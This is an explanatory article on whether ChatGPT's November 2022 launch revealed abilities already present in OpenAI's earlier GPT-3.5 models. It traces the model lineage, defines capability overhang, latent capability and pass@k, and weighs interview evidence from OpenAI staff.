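# The capability-overhang interpretation of ChatGPT and latent capability in base models

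## OpenAI's models before ChatGPT and what was new at its launch

ChatGPT is a conversational program that the American company OpenAI released on the web on 30 November 2022. It runs on a large language model, a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. According to the capability-overhang interpretation, ChatGPT mostly revealed abilities that OpenAI's earlier models already had but few people had noticed. Some of ChatGPT's makers have encouraged this interpretation by saying that developers had already had access to much the same models for most of a year. The opposing interpretation is that developers knew quite well what the models could do, and that the product made the difference because it was free, easy to use and open to almost any purpose.

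Both interpretations are claims about particular models, so it helps to know which models OpenAI had built by November 2022, how each was developed from earlier ones, and who could use it. OpenAI's confusing model names make this harder to work out.

### How OpenAI made these models

A language model begins with pretraining. The developer trains a neural network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large collection of text, adjusting the network's internal numbers, called parameters, to make its predictions more accurate. After enough of this training, the network assigns a high probability to "Celsius" following "water freezes at zero degrees". A model that has been pretrained but not yet trained to follow instructions or hold a conversation is called a base model.

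A base model continues text rather than following instructions. Given the line "Write a short story where a bear goes to the beach", it may well continue with a second writing exercise, since such lines often appear in lists of exercises. Users worked around this by prompting, which meant arranging the text so that the most likely continuation was the answer they wanted. To sort film reviews, for instance, a user could paste in three reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", and then a fourth without a label.

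A small change to a prompt could greatly affect the results. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, tested the base version of OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 on standard language tasks. When prompts ended in the word "Answer", the model gave usable replies on many of the datasets without any worked examples. When the researchers deleted that word, the share of usable replies fell sharply on most of the datasets they tried. A user who left it out could easily have concluded that the model could not do the task.

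Post-training covers everything the developer does to the model after pretraining. One part is instruction tuning, in which people write good answers to sample instructions and the model trains on those answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this to GPT-3 with 40 contractors and about 13,000 prompts. One of the paper's illustrative prompts is a request for a story in which a bear goes to the beach, befriends a seal and returns home. A contractor would write such a story, and the model would learn to respond to similar requests with similar text.

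Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) came next. The model writes several versions of the bear story and a contractor ranks them, perhaps marking down one in which the bear never gets home. From rankings like this on about 33,000 prompts, a second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts which answers a contractor would prefer. The language model then answers about 31,000 more prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the language model's parameters to make higher-scoring answers more likely.

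OpenAI also used a simpler method, which it named FeedME, short for "Feedback Made Easy". Human labellers rated samples of the models' own writing, and OpenAI used ordinary supervised learning to train on the human demonstrations and the samples that scored seven out of seven. FeedME uses human judgements but not PPO, which trains the model against a reward model's scores.

Before ChatGPT, outsiders reached these models mainly through OpenAI's API, a programming interface. For example, a shop could sort its customer reviews with a small program that sent each review to OpenAI inside a prompt and received the model's continuation. OpenAI charged by the amount of text. It also gave API customers the Playground, a web page where they could type prompts to a model directly.

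### The models from GPT-3 to gpt-3.5-turbo

OpenAI's model index, a documentation page for researchers, showed which models were derived from which, and Ye and colleagues used it for their account. The table follows that account and OpenAI's (2022) post announcing ChatGPT. The exact day in March 2022 comes from a forum post from the time, *Edit, Insert, and Completions in GPT-3*.

| Date | Model | Starting point | Training | Who could use it | What OpenAI left undisclosed |
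|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 (`davinci`) | None; a new base model with 175 billion parameters | Pretraining on internet text | Developers with API access, for which OpenAI kept a waitlist | – |
| 2021 | Codex | GPT-3 | Further training on code, mainly from public GitHub repositories | Developers in a free, limited beta; users of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant | – |
| 27 January 2022 | InstructGPT (`text-davinci-001` in the API) | GPT-3 | RLHF in the research paper; FeedME in the API | API customers, as the default model | At the time, how the API's training method differed from the paper's |
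| 15 March 2022 | `code-davinci-002` | "A descendant of GPT-3" | Training on ordinary text and billions of lines of public code | Developers in the Codex beta | How its training differed from GPT-3's |
| 15 March 2022 | `text-davinci-002` | `code-davinci-002` | FeedME | API customers | Which tasks the supervised training covered |
| 28 November 2022 | `text-davinci-003` | An "improvement" on `text-davinci-002` | RLHF with PPO | API customers | Whether training continued from `text-davinci-002` itself |
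| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | "A model in the GPT-3.5 series" | Supervised training on dialogues, then RLHF | The public, free of charge | Which GPT-3.5 model; how many dialogues |
| 1 March 2023 | `gpt-3.5-turbo` | `text-davinci-003`, on Ye and colleagues' account | Optimisation for chat | API customers | Its size and the details of its training |

The most awkward gap is between GPT-3 and `code-davinci-002`, the base model of the GPT-3.5 series. OpenAI's documentation did not specify how training differed between the two series, so Ye and colleagues connected them with a dashed arrow. Because GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models descend from different base models, the whole difference between them cannot be attributed to post-training.

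Eleven days after the launch, researchers outside OpenAI published a reconstruction of the GPT-3.5 family (Fu, Peng and Khot, 2022). They wrote that ChatGPT far exceeded many researchers' expectations, which were based on the original GPT-3. If so, part of the surprise came from comparing ChatGPT with a two-year-old model, even though `text-davinci-002` had been on sale since the spring.

OpenAI wrote only that ChatGPT came from a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training in early 2022. That timing fits `code-davinci-002` or `text-davinci-002` better than `text-davinci-003`, which came out two days before ChatGPT. But a release date does not show when training ended, so OpenAI's description is not enough to identify the model.

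Willison (2023), in *OpenAI: Introducing ChatGPT and Whisper APIs*, described `gpt-3.5-turbo` as a new model on the day it was released and noted that it was a tenth of the price of `text-davinci-003`. Many academic tests of "ChatGPT" used `gpt-3.5-turbo`, so their results may not hold for the ChatGPT released in November 2022.

### Two confusions about the names

In the InstructGPT research of January 2022, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. Some accounts call InstructGPT a version of GPT-3.5, but this research did not use GPT-3.5.

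The mistake is understandable, because OpenAI also used "InstructGPT" as the name of a product line. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists `text-davinci-001`, `text-davinci-002` and `text-davinci-003` under "InstructGPT models", although only `text-davinci-001` descends from the GPT-3 base model. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models* lists `text-davinci-001` under GPT-3 and the other two under GPT-3.5. OpenAI did not use the name GPT-3.5 from the start. Its March 2022 announcement presented `text-davinci-002` as the latest GPT-3.

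OpenAI lists `code-davinci-002` among its base models, but Rickard (2023) mistakenly described it in *GPT Lineage* as a combination of Codex with InstructGPT's instruction tuning.

Models that shared the InstructGPT name were also trained differently. In a footnote to *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI said that the InstructGPT models in its API used a "slightly different" method from the one in the paper. Its model index later identified that method as FeedME. The experiments in the InstructGPT paper are therefore not direct evidence about `text-davinci-001` or `text-davinci-002`, the models that paying developers were using. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* describes `text-davinci-003` as a "true" RLHF model, unlike `text-davinci-002`. Scale AI supplied the human feedback for `text-davinci-003`, so it knew the training at first hand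 but also had an interest in the result. The difference matters for the claim that developers had much the same model for most of a year, because for nearly all of that time the GPT-3.5 models available to them had not gone through the PPO stage that ChatGPT went through.

The other confusion is treating two products as one model because they share a base. AIwire (2022) reported a week after the launch that ChatGPT "is based on text-davinci-003", but OpenAI did not state this in its announcement. Even if that were true, ChatGPT had further training on dialogues, and further training changes what a model does. `text-davinci-002` and `text-davinci-003` both belong to the GPT-3.5 family, yet when Scale AI asked each of them for a rhyming poem about winter in New York, only `text-davinci-003` produced one that rhymed throughout. Two models with a common base plausibly have much the same underlying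 knowledge, but a user of one could not necessarily have got the same results from the other.

### The GPT-3.5 base model that outsiders could query

The best way to find out what GPT-3.5 could do before post-training is to test its base model, `code-davinci-002`, which outsiders could use for a time. OpenAI offered it under the Codex name as a tool for programmers, so a developer looking for a general-purpose writing model had little reason to try it.

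OpenAI announced on Monday 20 March 2023 that it would close Codex that Thursday. By then, about a hundred academic papers had relied on Codex models, according to AI as Normal Technology's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models*. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023) reported that, after complaints, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that researchers would keep their access. Researchers had to apply, and OpenAI offered the access only "for a limited period of time". The model code-davinci-002 was still running on 2 June, when OpenAI posted a short service notice, *Outage on code-davinci-002* (2023). In July OpenAI set 4 January 2024 as the model's final shutdown date.

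OpenAI did not replace `code-davinci-002` with another GPT-3.5 base model. It recommended `gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct` instead, as it did for users of the InstructGPT models. It did release a base model with the confusingly similar name `davinci-002`, but its documentation describes this as a successor to the GPT-3 base models. Direct comparisons between the GPT-3.5 base model and its descendants therefore come from a window of less than two years, and some used small samples. Ye and colleagues tested `code-davinci-002` on 100 samples per dataset, but tested `text-davinci-003` and `gpt-3.5-turbo` on the full datasets. `gpt-3.5-turbo` is itself scheduled for retirement on 23 October 2026.

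### What the launch added

The first addition was training on dialogue. OpenAI had human trainers write conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. It mixed these with the InstructGPT data, which it converted to dialogue. To collect data for the reward model, OpenAI took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked chatbot messages at random, sampled several alternatives for each, and had trainers rank them. It repeated this process several times. OpenAI said the methods were otherwise the same as InstructGPT's.

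OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to answer follow-up questions, admit mistakes, challenge false premises and refuse inappropriate requests. People had already been trying to converse with the older models, whose training was not designed for conversation. In the sample of API prompts that Ouyang and colleagues had contractors sort, 8.4 per cent were chat.

The problems of prompting persisted after dialogue training. OpenAI warned at launch that ChatGPT might claim not to know the answer to a question, then answer it correctly when it was slightly reworded. The company also reported that training a model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could have answered, so post-training can evidently hide abilities as well as bring them out.

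The chat page was also new, although customers could already type to an OpenAI model in the Playground. There they worked on a stretch of text, which the model would complete or, from March 2022, edit. On the ChatGPT page, a visitor could ask a question, read the reply, ask another question and flag a bad answer on the spot. OpenAI gave such feedback as a main reason for the release. Altman called the release "an early demo of what's possible" in his announcement, which Willison (2025) reprinted on its third anniversary.

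ChatGPT was also free during its "research preview," for which OpenAI had set no end date. OpenAI charged API customers, who were mostly people building software, for every piece of text.

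## What capability overhang and latent capability mean

Soon after ChatGPT's launch, people began to explain its success with the phrase "capability overhang". The phrase is slightly older than ChatGPT and has quite different meanings. Some people use it for abilities that nobody has found yet, and others for abilities that anyone could use but few people do. Evidence for one is often not evidence for the other, so the claim that ChatGPT revealed an overhang is hard to judge until the speaker says which they mean.

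### Hardware overhang

Writers on AI discussed hardware overhang well before capability overhang. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) compared a processor of the time, running at two billion cycles a second, with a neuron, which fires at most about a hundred times a second. In his view, engineers had built extremely fast computers without knowing how to make them think. If someone worked out how to write a program that could think, the computers to run it would already exist, and AI could improve very suddenly.

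Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, cited estimates of the human brain's computing capacity that ranged from 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second. The fastest supercomputer of November 2012 could perform 10^16, although they warned that the two kinds of operation are not directly comparable. If hardware kept improving while software lagged, people might soon be able to run thousands or millions of copies of the first human-level program. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* also describes the opposite case, in which the software arrives while the hardware is still expensive, so powerful AI systems stay rare for a while.

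Even this older term never had a settled meaning. *Taboo "compute overhang"*, a short post, describes an informal poll of friends who defined it differently. The most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The post rejects this as not a useful concept and focuses instead on how quickly developers could scale up the largest training runs. *Are we in an AI overhang?*, written after GPT-3 came out, used the word similarly. It considered how far developers could scale such models just by spending more, up to public investment on the scale of the Apollo programme.

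In all these uses, something valuable has accumulated, but people can't use it because one thing is missing. With a hardware overhang, the missing thing is a program, so the powerful AI system does not exist yet. With a capability overhang, the developer has already trained the model, but people don't know what it can do.

### Abilities that nobody has tested

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, explained how a developer could train a model and still not know what it can do, though it did not use the word "overhang". Developers can predict a model's average error in predicting text quite accurately from its size, its training data and the computing power used, but the paper pointed out that particular abilities are much harder to predict. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got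 three-digit additions right less than 1 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for the 13-billion-parameter version and 80 per cent for the full 175-billion-parameter model. The paper compared this to weather, which is harder to forecast for a given day than as a seasonal average.

The addition figures show that a large model can have an ability that smaller ones lack, but that ability is no longer hidden once someone tests for it. A separate argument in the paper matters more for capability overhang. A language model accepts any text as input, and nobody can try every input, so whole areas of competence may go unnoticed until someone happens to type the right thing. To illustrate this, the researchers asked language models to predict which defendants in a Florida county would reoffend, a task for which developers did not typically use such models. They believed that nobody should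 use language models for it, and chose it as a clear example of how a harmful ability could emerge unnoticed as models grew.

Jack Clark, a co-author of the paper and co-founder of Anthropic, also writes the AI research newsletter *Import AI*. In issue 310, published on 28 November 2022, two days before ChatGPT appeared, he wrote that the field had a "Capability Overhang problem". He was commenting on a list of 137 abilities that language models had shown only at larger sizes, including unscrambling words and answering questions on college medicine. He pointed out that researchers knew of these abilities only because somebody had built and run a test for each. He asked about the abilities that nobody had thought to test for, and concluded that "today's models are far more capable than we think".

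The list shows only that researchers could not foresee certain abilities from the performance of smaller models. Tests had already found every ability on it, so it cannot show how many others remain. Clark reasoned that tests had covered only a small part of what people might ask of a language model, and that models probably had unforeseen abilities in the rest too. This is plausible, but it gives no estimate of the overhang's size, and the models would presumably fail many of the untested tasks.

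In December 2022 a technology journalist quoted Clark's remarks to explain the excitement about ChatGPT. The journalist defined capability overhang as Clark had, as skills within AI systems that researchers had not yet investigated, but then argued that the real bottleneck had been access, since OpenAI had previously sold GPT-3 only through its API. These explanations differ, because an ability that paying customers use every day has already been discovered, however few customers there are. The journalist linked the two by arguing that a crowd of internet users will try far more things than any research team could, so opening up access also speeds up discovery.

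Clark kept to the original meaning. In March 2023 he wrote that GPT-4, like GPT-3, had a capability overhang, because neither OpenAI nor the companies deploying the model knew everything it could do. He added that they could not know all the ways it might be misused either.

### OpenAI's new definition

In January 2026 OpenAI gave the phrase a different meaning. Its report *Ending the Capability Overhang*, addressed mainly to governments, defines the overhang as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them. "Adoption gap" is a plainer name for this. Clark was worried about abilities for which no test existed, whereas OpenAI's report treats the abilities as established and cites test results as evidence. In one test, GPT-5.2 completed about 70 per cent of a set of professional tasks to the level of industry experts.

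To measure the gap, OpenAI counted reasoning tokens, the pieces of text a model produces while it works through a problem before replying. It looked only at ChatGPT Plus subscribers, who all pay for the same plan. A subscriber at the 95th percentile used seven times as many reasoning tokens in a month as the median subscriber. Per message, the difference was almost threefold. If the two figures describe similar people, the heavy user also sent about two and a half times as many messages, so part of the sevenfold gap comes from more frequent use.

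This method compares users with one another, so the result is weak evidence of what ChatGPT could do for them. The ratio would stay at seven if every subscriber doubled their use, and would fall to one, suggesting no overhang, if they all used ChatGPT equally little. OpenAI reported that its own employees used 15 times as many reasoning tokens as the typical Plus subscriber, which suggests that the 95th percentile is far below any limit, but there is no reason to think the employees have reached one either. According to a footnote in the report, the measure is an imperfect proxy and does not capture the tools' true capability ceiling.

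Reasoning tokens also measure effort rather than benefit. A subscriber who mostly asks for recipes may have no use for seven times as much reasoning. OpenAI cited a survey of 9,000 workers in which those who used more advanced features reported saving more time, but people whose work suits ChatGPT would probably do both. The measure also covers only Plus subscribers. OpenAI acknowledged that subscribers in poorer countries may be unusually keen users, because the $20 monthly subscription is a larger share of income there. It also argued that the measure understates the gap, because it leaves out the most advanced users, who tend to have more expensive plans or use the API.

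Low use is easier to establish. According to the same report, 19 per cent of active ChatGPT Enterprise users had never tried data analysis and 14 per cent had never used reasoning. Evans (2026) makes a similar observation in *How will OpenAI compete?*, using other OpenAI figures. Four in five ChatGPT users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or under three a day, and only about 5 per cent of users paid.

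Evans, a technology analyst, did not accept OpenAI's explanation for this. He wrote that talk of a "capability gap" looked like a way to avoid admitting that ChatGPT lacks clear product-market fit, a good match between a product and what many customers want. A better model may not help someone who cannot think of anything to do with ChatGPT this week, and a chat window may be the wrong product for many tasks. OpenAI's proposed remedies lean towards training and wider access, while Evans's account implies that somebody has to invent better products. The usage figures fit both explanations, but neither explanation is relevant to Clark's question about abilities that nobody has found.

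### Four different gaps

The phrase "capability overhang" can cover at least four situations, and different things would bring each to an end.

| Situation | Example | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows that the model has the ability | An ability for which nobody has written a test, as Clark described | More testing and experiment |
| Only the developer knows | Whatever OpenAI's staff had seen ChatGPT do before 30 November 2022 | Publication or a public demonstration |
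| Outsiders know, but most of them cannot use the model | GPT-3 in 2020, for developers on OpenAI's waitlist | Wider release or lower prices |
| People can use the model for the task, but do not | ChatGPT Enterprise users who have never tried data analysis | Training, a better product or a stronger reason to use it |

Real cases do not always fit into one row of the table. Ganguli and colleagues described AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game whose makers had fine-tuned GPT-3 to tell adventure stories. Players worked out how to steer the game to any topic they liked, which in effect gave them general access to GPT-3. They had to discover the right inputs, but the abilities they reached were mostly ones OpenAI had already described. The table also has no row for abilities that users find before the developer does.

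ChatGPT's launch could have narrowed several of these gaps at once, but each requires different evidence. One would need an example of an ability that neither OpenAI nor its API customers had seen before the launch to show that it exposed unknown abilities. Free public access to what customers had been paying for is enough to show that it widened access. A rise in use alone doesn't prove either, since people may also have come because the model had improved.

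### Latent capability and the effort needed to show it

All four gaps concern what people know about a model, or whether they can and do use it, whereas latent capability is a property of the model itself. It is an ability that a model does not show in ordinary use, but does show when someone makes a stated and limited effort to bring it out. Researchers call that effort elicitation, and it can include rewriting the prompt, sampling many answers, connecting the model to tools such as a calculator, or light fine-tuning (a small amount of extra training).

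The limit on this effort is the elicitation budget. Once a tester has fixed a budget, the size of the latent capability on a task is a simple subtraction:

elicitation gap = best score with any method the budget permits − score in default use

Suppose a model solves 40 out of 100 arithmetic problems when the prompt contains only the question. It solves 55 when the prompt also includes worked examples, and 90 when it has a calculator as well. The gap is 15 points if we allow only changes to the prompt and 50 if we also allow tools, though much of the larger gap comes from the calculator. Saying that the model "has" 50 points of latent arithmetic ability would be misleading without mentioning that the figure includes the calculator's contribution.

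Under this definition, a larger budget can increase the gap but never reduce it, because every method that the smaller budget permitted is still available. Any measured gap is a minimum, since testers try only some of the permitted methods and may miss the best one. The gap also depends on what counts as default use. In Ye and colleagues' tests of GPT-3, for example, a tester would find a good deal of latent capability if the default prompt lacked the closing word "Answer", and less if the default prompt included it.

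Fine-tuning creates a bigger problem for the definition. If the budget allowed as much further training as pretraining required, a tester could take a neural network with random parameters, which can do nothing useful, and train it on a huge collection of text until it became something like GPT-3. By the definition, all of GPT-3's abilities would then have been latent in the random network. The term would no longer distinguish a model that has an ability from one that could only acquire it.

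So the amount of fine-tuning has to be small compared with pretraining, but there is no natural threshold. InstructGPT's supervised training used a tiny amount of text compared with GPT-3's pretraining data. Codex is a harder case, because its further training on code arguably taught GPT-3 to program rather than bringing out a skill it already had.

In such cases, a tester can give the same fine-tuning to a much smaller model, or to an untrained network of the same size, and compare the results. If the comparison model does just as well, the fine-tuning probably supplied the ability. If it stays far behind, the original model must already have had something the comparison model lacked, although this could be a general readiness to learn the task rather than the finished skill.

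The budget should also limit how much information the tester may supply. Even a short prompt can contain the solution to a problem, and repeating that solution shows only that the model can copy. Fine-tuning on a small set of examples has the same problem if the test questions are among them.

### Repeated attempts and lucky guesses

Sampling many answers is one of the easiest elicitation methods to describe mathematically. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

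Say that each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. This gives:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 2 per cent, a single attempt nearly always fails. Ten attempts include at least one correct answer about 18 per cent of the time, and 100 attempts about 87 per cent of the time. An ability that most users would never notice can therefore look quite strong to a tester who samples 100 answers. Researchers use this measure to study whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable.

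The formula applies to one problem at a time, and applying it to a model's average score on a whole test can be badly misleading. Suppose a model succeeds 4 per cent of the time on half of the problems and never on the other half. Its average is still 2 per cent, but its pass@100 is only about 49 per cent, because no number of attempts helps with the second half. The attempts must also differ. If the software always picks the most probable token, 100 attempts will normally produce the same answer.

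A high pass@k is useful only to someone who can tell which answer is right. A programmer can run 100 candidate programs against a set of tests and keep one that passes. Someone who gets 100 different answers to a medical question has no such check, and if they pick one at random, their chance of being right is back to 2 per cent.

Multiple-choice questions pose a more basic problem because someone with no ability can get a nearly perfect pass@16 by guessing. With four options, a blind guess has a 25 per cent chance of being right, but the chance that at least one of 16 guesses is right, which is what pass@16 measures, is about 99 per cent. If the guesser instead had to submit their most frequent answer, breaking ties at random, they would be right only 25 per cent of the time.

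Testers should therefore compare pass@k with the success rate of blind guessing over the same number of attempts. This comparison is much more informative when there are many possible answers. If the answer could be any whole number from 0 to 999, 100 blind guesses would include the right one less than 10 per cent of the time, so a model that reached 87 per cent would clearly be doing better than guessing.

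Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who experimented with GPT-3 at length, noticed that a sample can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. If GPT-3 writes a good parody of a poem, it can evidently do so with at least that prompt, but a bad parody may be the prompt's fault. In *Scaling hypothesis*, Branwen also urged people to read GPT-3's samples because standard benchmarks missed much of the variety in what it could do.

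A success proves an ability only if the tester can rule out luck and copying, for instance by checking that the poem is not in the training data. Failures also provide some evidence. If the true success rate on a problem were 3 per cent or more, 100 independent attempts would all fail less than 5 per cent of the time. A tester who sees 100 failures can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 3 per cent for that prompt. Another wording may have a very different rate, as OpenAI's launch warning about reworded questions suggests.

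## The argument that ChatGPT revealed existing capability

The case for an overhang at ChatGPT's launch joins a claim about OpenAI's models to a claim about what people knew of them. Its supporters have mostly made it in passing, in interviews and forum comments. Written out in full, it runs roughly like this:

1. OpenAI made ChatGPT by tuning a base model that already existed and was in use.
2. The abilities that impressed people came from that base model.
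3. Post-training changed how readily those abilities appeared, and added few new ones.
4. Before the launch most people, including experts, underrated those abilities.

Therefore, models that OpenAI had already deployed held substantial capability that people had not recognised.

If the first three premises are true, the capability existed before the launch. The fourth adds that people had missed it. The argument also needs to be about the same abilities throughout. If the base model supplied ChatGPT's knowledge of programming, but people were astonished by how well it held a conversation, their astonishment would be poor evidence that they had underrated the base model.

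Much of the evidence for the first and third premises comes from the people who built ChatGPT. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Heaven (2023) interviewed four of them for MIT Technology Review three months after the launch: Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team; John Schulman, a co-founder; Liam Fedus, a scientist; and Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy.

### Was the model already in use?

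Leike told Heaven that the same basic models had been in the API for almost a year before ChatGPT came out. Fedus said that OpenAI had fine-tuned ChatGPT from the same language model as InstructGPT, using similar methods. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Schulman confirmed the launch post's account of a GPT-3.5 model that finished training in early 2022.

Leike's "almost a year" slightly overstates the time. The first tuned GPT-3.5 model, `text-davinci-002`, had been on sale for eight and a half months when ChatGPT launched. InstructGPT had been the API default for ten months, which fits his phrase better, but that model came from GPT-3. Heaven's article calls InstructGPT a version of GPT-3.5, and Fedus's remark is right only if he meant the later models that OpenAI sold under the same name.

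These points weaken the first premise only slightly, since eight months is plenty of time for developers to try a model. A more important qualification is that most customers used tuned versions of the base model rather than the base model itself.

To refute the premise, someone would have to show that OpenAI did substantial new pretraining for ChatGPT after it released the GPT-3.5 models. OpenAI's internal training records could settle this. The public statements all suggest that it did not.

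### Did the abilities come from the base model?

Schulman told Patel that GPT-3.5 was "quite good at language and code" and that his team soon noticed how useful it was for programming help. An early version of the chat assistant could also browse the web, but the team later put less emphasis on browsing because the model already contained so much knowledge.

ChatGPT's broad knowledge must have come mainly from pretraining, since people writing sample conversations by hand could cover only a tiny part of what it could discuss. This reasoning works less well for conversational skills, such as admitting a mistake, because the sample conversations were meant to teach those skills.

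Researchers could test the second premise by applying ChatGPT's post-training to a weaker base model, such as the original GPT-3. If the resulting model could do everything that impressed people about ChatGPT, the GPT-3.5 base model would not be the source of the difference. OpenAI has not published such an experiment, so researchers have had to infer where the abilities came from by comparing the models it released.

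### What did post-training add?

In January 2022, ten months before the launch, OpenAI published a version of the third premise in its post on InstructGPT. It wrote that one way to think about the training was that it "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out by prompting alone. OpenAI reasoned that the training could teach the model only a limited amount because it used less than 2 per cent of the computing power and data used in pretraining.

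This argument is reasonable, but it isn't a measurement. How much a model learns depends on the content of the training data as well as the amount, and a small, well-chosen set of examples might teach a narrow skill from scratch. OpenAI also concedes that prompting had not been enough. The abilities were therefore latent if fine-tuning counts as elicitation, but may not have been if only prompting does, since a customer who could only write prompts might never have found them.

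Schulman told Heaven that the models' raw technical capabilities, "as assessed by standard benchmarks", did not differ substantially, but that ChatGPT was more accessible and usable. He said it was better at inferring what users wanted, and that users could get what they wanted by going back and forth with it. Leike agreed that ChatGPT was not fundamentally more capable than what OpenAI had before. He thought people were responding to a model that OpenAI had aligned better with what they wanted to do.

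The qualification about benchmarks matters because most standard tests of the time asked self-contained questions and scored the answers. A model could become much better at following a long conversation, or at asking what an unclear request meant, without scoring higher on them. Schulman's statement is therefore good evidence that post-training added little of what the tests measured, but weak evidence about its other effects.

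Fedus's account is harder to fit into the argument. He said that OpenAI had added some conversational data and adjusted the training process a bit, and had not wanted to oversell the result as a fundamental advance. But he added that the conversational data turned out to have a big positive impact. If so, one of the few differences between ChatGPT and its predecessors mattered a great deal, and it came from post-training.

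Supporters of the overhang argument can reply that the data had a large effect on how readily abilities appeared, as the third premise predicts. Schulman's later account partly supports them. He told Patel that the instruction-following models had a poorly defined task, roughly to complete a text in a nice or helpful way, which confused both the model and the people labelling its answers. With chat, the labellers had an intuitive idea of how a helpful robot should behave, so the model learned more consistent behaviour.

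Schulman also said that the chat models had a much better sense of their own limitations. He was excited to find that fairly simple methods could reduce blatant fabrication, which many people had considered a basic flaw of language models. That sounds more like a new ability. But he also said in the interview that models have some understanding of what they know and don't know, so chat training may have taught the model to act on that understanding. He described no test that could distinguish these two possibilities.

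Patel asked whether anyone could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. "Not exactly," Schulman replied. He could not remember which models customers could fine-tune, but thought that with GPT-3.5 they could have made something "decently close". He thought one round of training on human-written answers would not have been enough, because it is hard to train a model to match text it would not have produced itself, even when that text is excellent. Developers would have needed several rounds in which people edited the model's own answers, a process he called non-trivial.

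Schulman also thought that putting a chat interface on another OpenAI instruction-following model trained with reinforcement learning, evidently `text-davinci-003`, would have come decently close to ChatGPT. That model was good at writing and poetry, but worse than ChatGPT at getting facts right and acknowledging its limits. Customers had it for only two days before ChatGPT appeared, so its abilities are weak evidence of what they could have built during the rest of 2022.

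*Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, an online essay from January 2023, argued that RLHF was not very important commercially at the time because imitation learning (training a model to copy good answers) worked nearly as well. If that is right, reinforcement learning added little, but post-training as a whole may still have added a lot, since imitation learning is a kind of post-training.

The third premise would fail if researchers found many tasks that ChatGPT did reliably but that the earlier GPT-3.5 models could not do, even with many prompts and repeated samples. These tasks would need to include the conversational ones that benchmarks left out. They would also need to be among those that impressed people, since the premise is compatible with ChatGPT having a few new abilities.

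### Surprise at popularity and surprise at ability

The fourth premise is about what people believed before the launch. The usual evidence for it is that ChatGPT surprised everyone, including OpenAI, though the company's staff were mainly surprised by something else.

All four of Heaven's interviewees said they had not expected so many people to use ChatGPT. Schulman had expected people to find it intuitive and had expected it to gain a following, but not to become so popular with the general public. Leike said the team still did not understand why it had spread so fast. Their surprise was about the public's response, and none of them told Heaven that ChatGPT had turned out to have an ability they thought it lacked. Agarwal said the staff worked on the models so much that they sometimes forgot how surprising the models could be to outsiders.

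Some of their colleagues had expected even less. According to a Forbes report that Willison quotes, Greg Brockman, another co-founder, said that "none of us were that enamored by it". OpenAI had shelved the chatbot that autumn to work on more specialised products, and changed its mind in November after those failed to catch on inside the company. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, said he had not known whether ChatGPT was any good. According to Business Insider, he explained that it gave wrong answers to factual questions and that he feared people would find it boring.

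This does little to support the fourth premise, because it doesn't show that even ChatGPT's makers underrated its abilities. Sutskever was right about the wrong answers, which OpenAI's own launch post listed first among ChatGPT's limitations. He misjudged the model's appeal because he expected people to care about those errors more than they did.

OpenAI's staff also had a better model to compare ChatGPT with. Schulman told Patel that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and that the first versions tuned to follow instructions were unreliable but sometimes gave amazing answers. As a result, people at OpenAI "forgot about chat for a little while." Fu and colleagues reported that many outsiders were comparing ChatGPT with the original GPT-3.

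Their report of exceeded expectations does describe surprise at ability. So does a remark by the investor Paul Graham, which New Atlas' *ChatGPT* quotes. Two days after the launch, Graham wrote that he was struck by who had been impressed, since these were not people who got excited about every new thing. But surprise at ChatGPT's abilities supports the fourth premise only if the older models had those abilities too. Someone who thought in 2020 that GPT-3 was not very strong may have been right, and may never have tried its successors.

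### What language researchers knew

The best evidence about experts comes from Quanta Magazine (2025), which interviewed 19 current and former researchers in natural language processing (NLP). Several of them were most surprised in 2020, by GPT-3. Christopher Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania got early access and tried it on the subjects of his recent students' dissertations. He thought he could reproduce in a month what had taken one student five years. Christopher Potts of Stanford gave it logic questions to prove that it was a party trick, but eventually admitted to his group that it was much more than that.

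Others reacted most strongly to ChatGPT. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI recalled that problems many researchers were working on disappeared in a day. At a leading conference a week after the launch, people asked whether it would be the field's last. Liam Dugan, then a doctoral student, had dismissed the strongest believers in larger models that summer. Callison-Burch said that he had not predicted ChatGPT and doubted anyone had, but that his experience with GPT-3 had prepared him for it.

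These are recollections from more than two years later, and hindsight may have distorted them. They also mix surprise at what ChatGPT could do with alarm about careers. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Fleisig and colleagues, 2024) is ambiguous in the same way. It says the "astonishing success" of ChatGPT and similar systems had triggered an existential crisis among many NLP researchers, but a researcher could feel such a crisis without having misjudged any earlier model.

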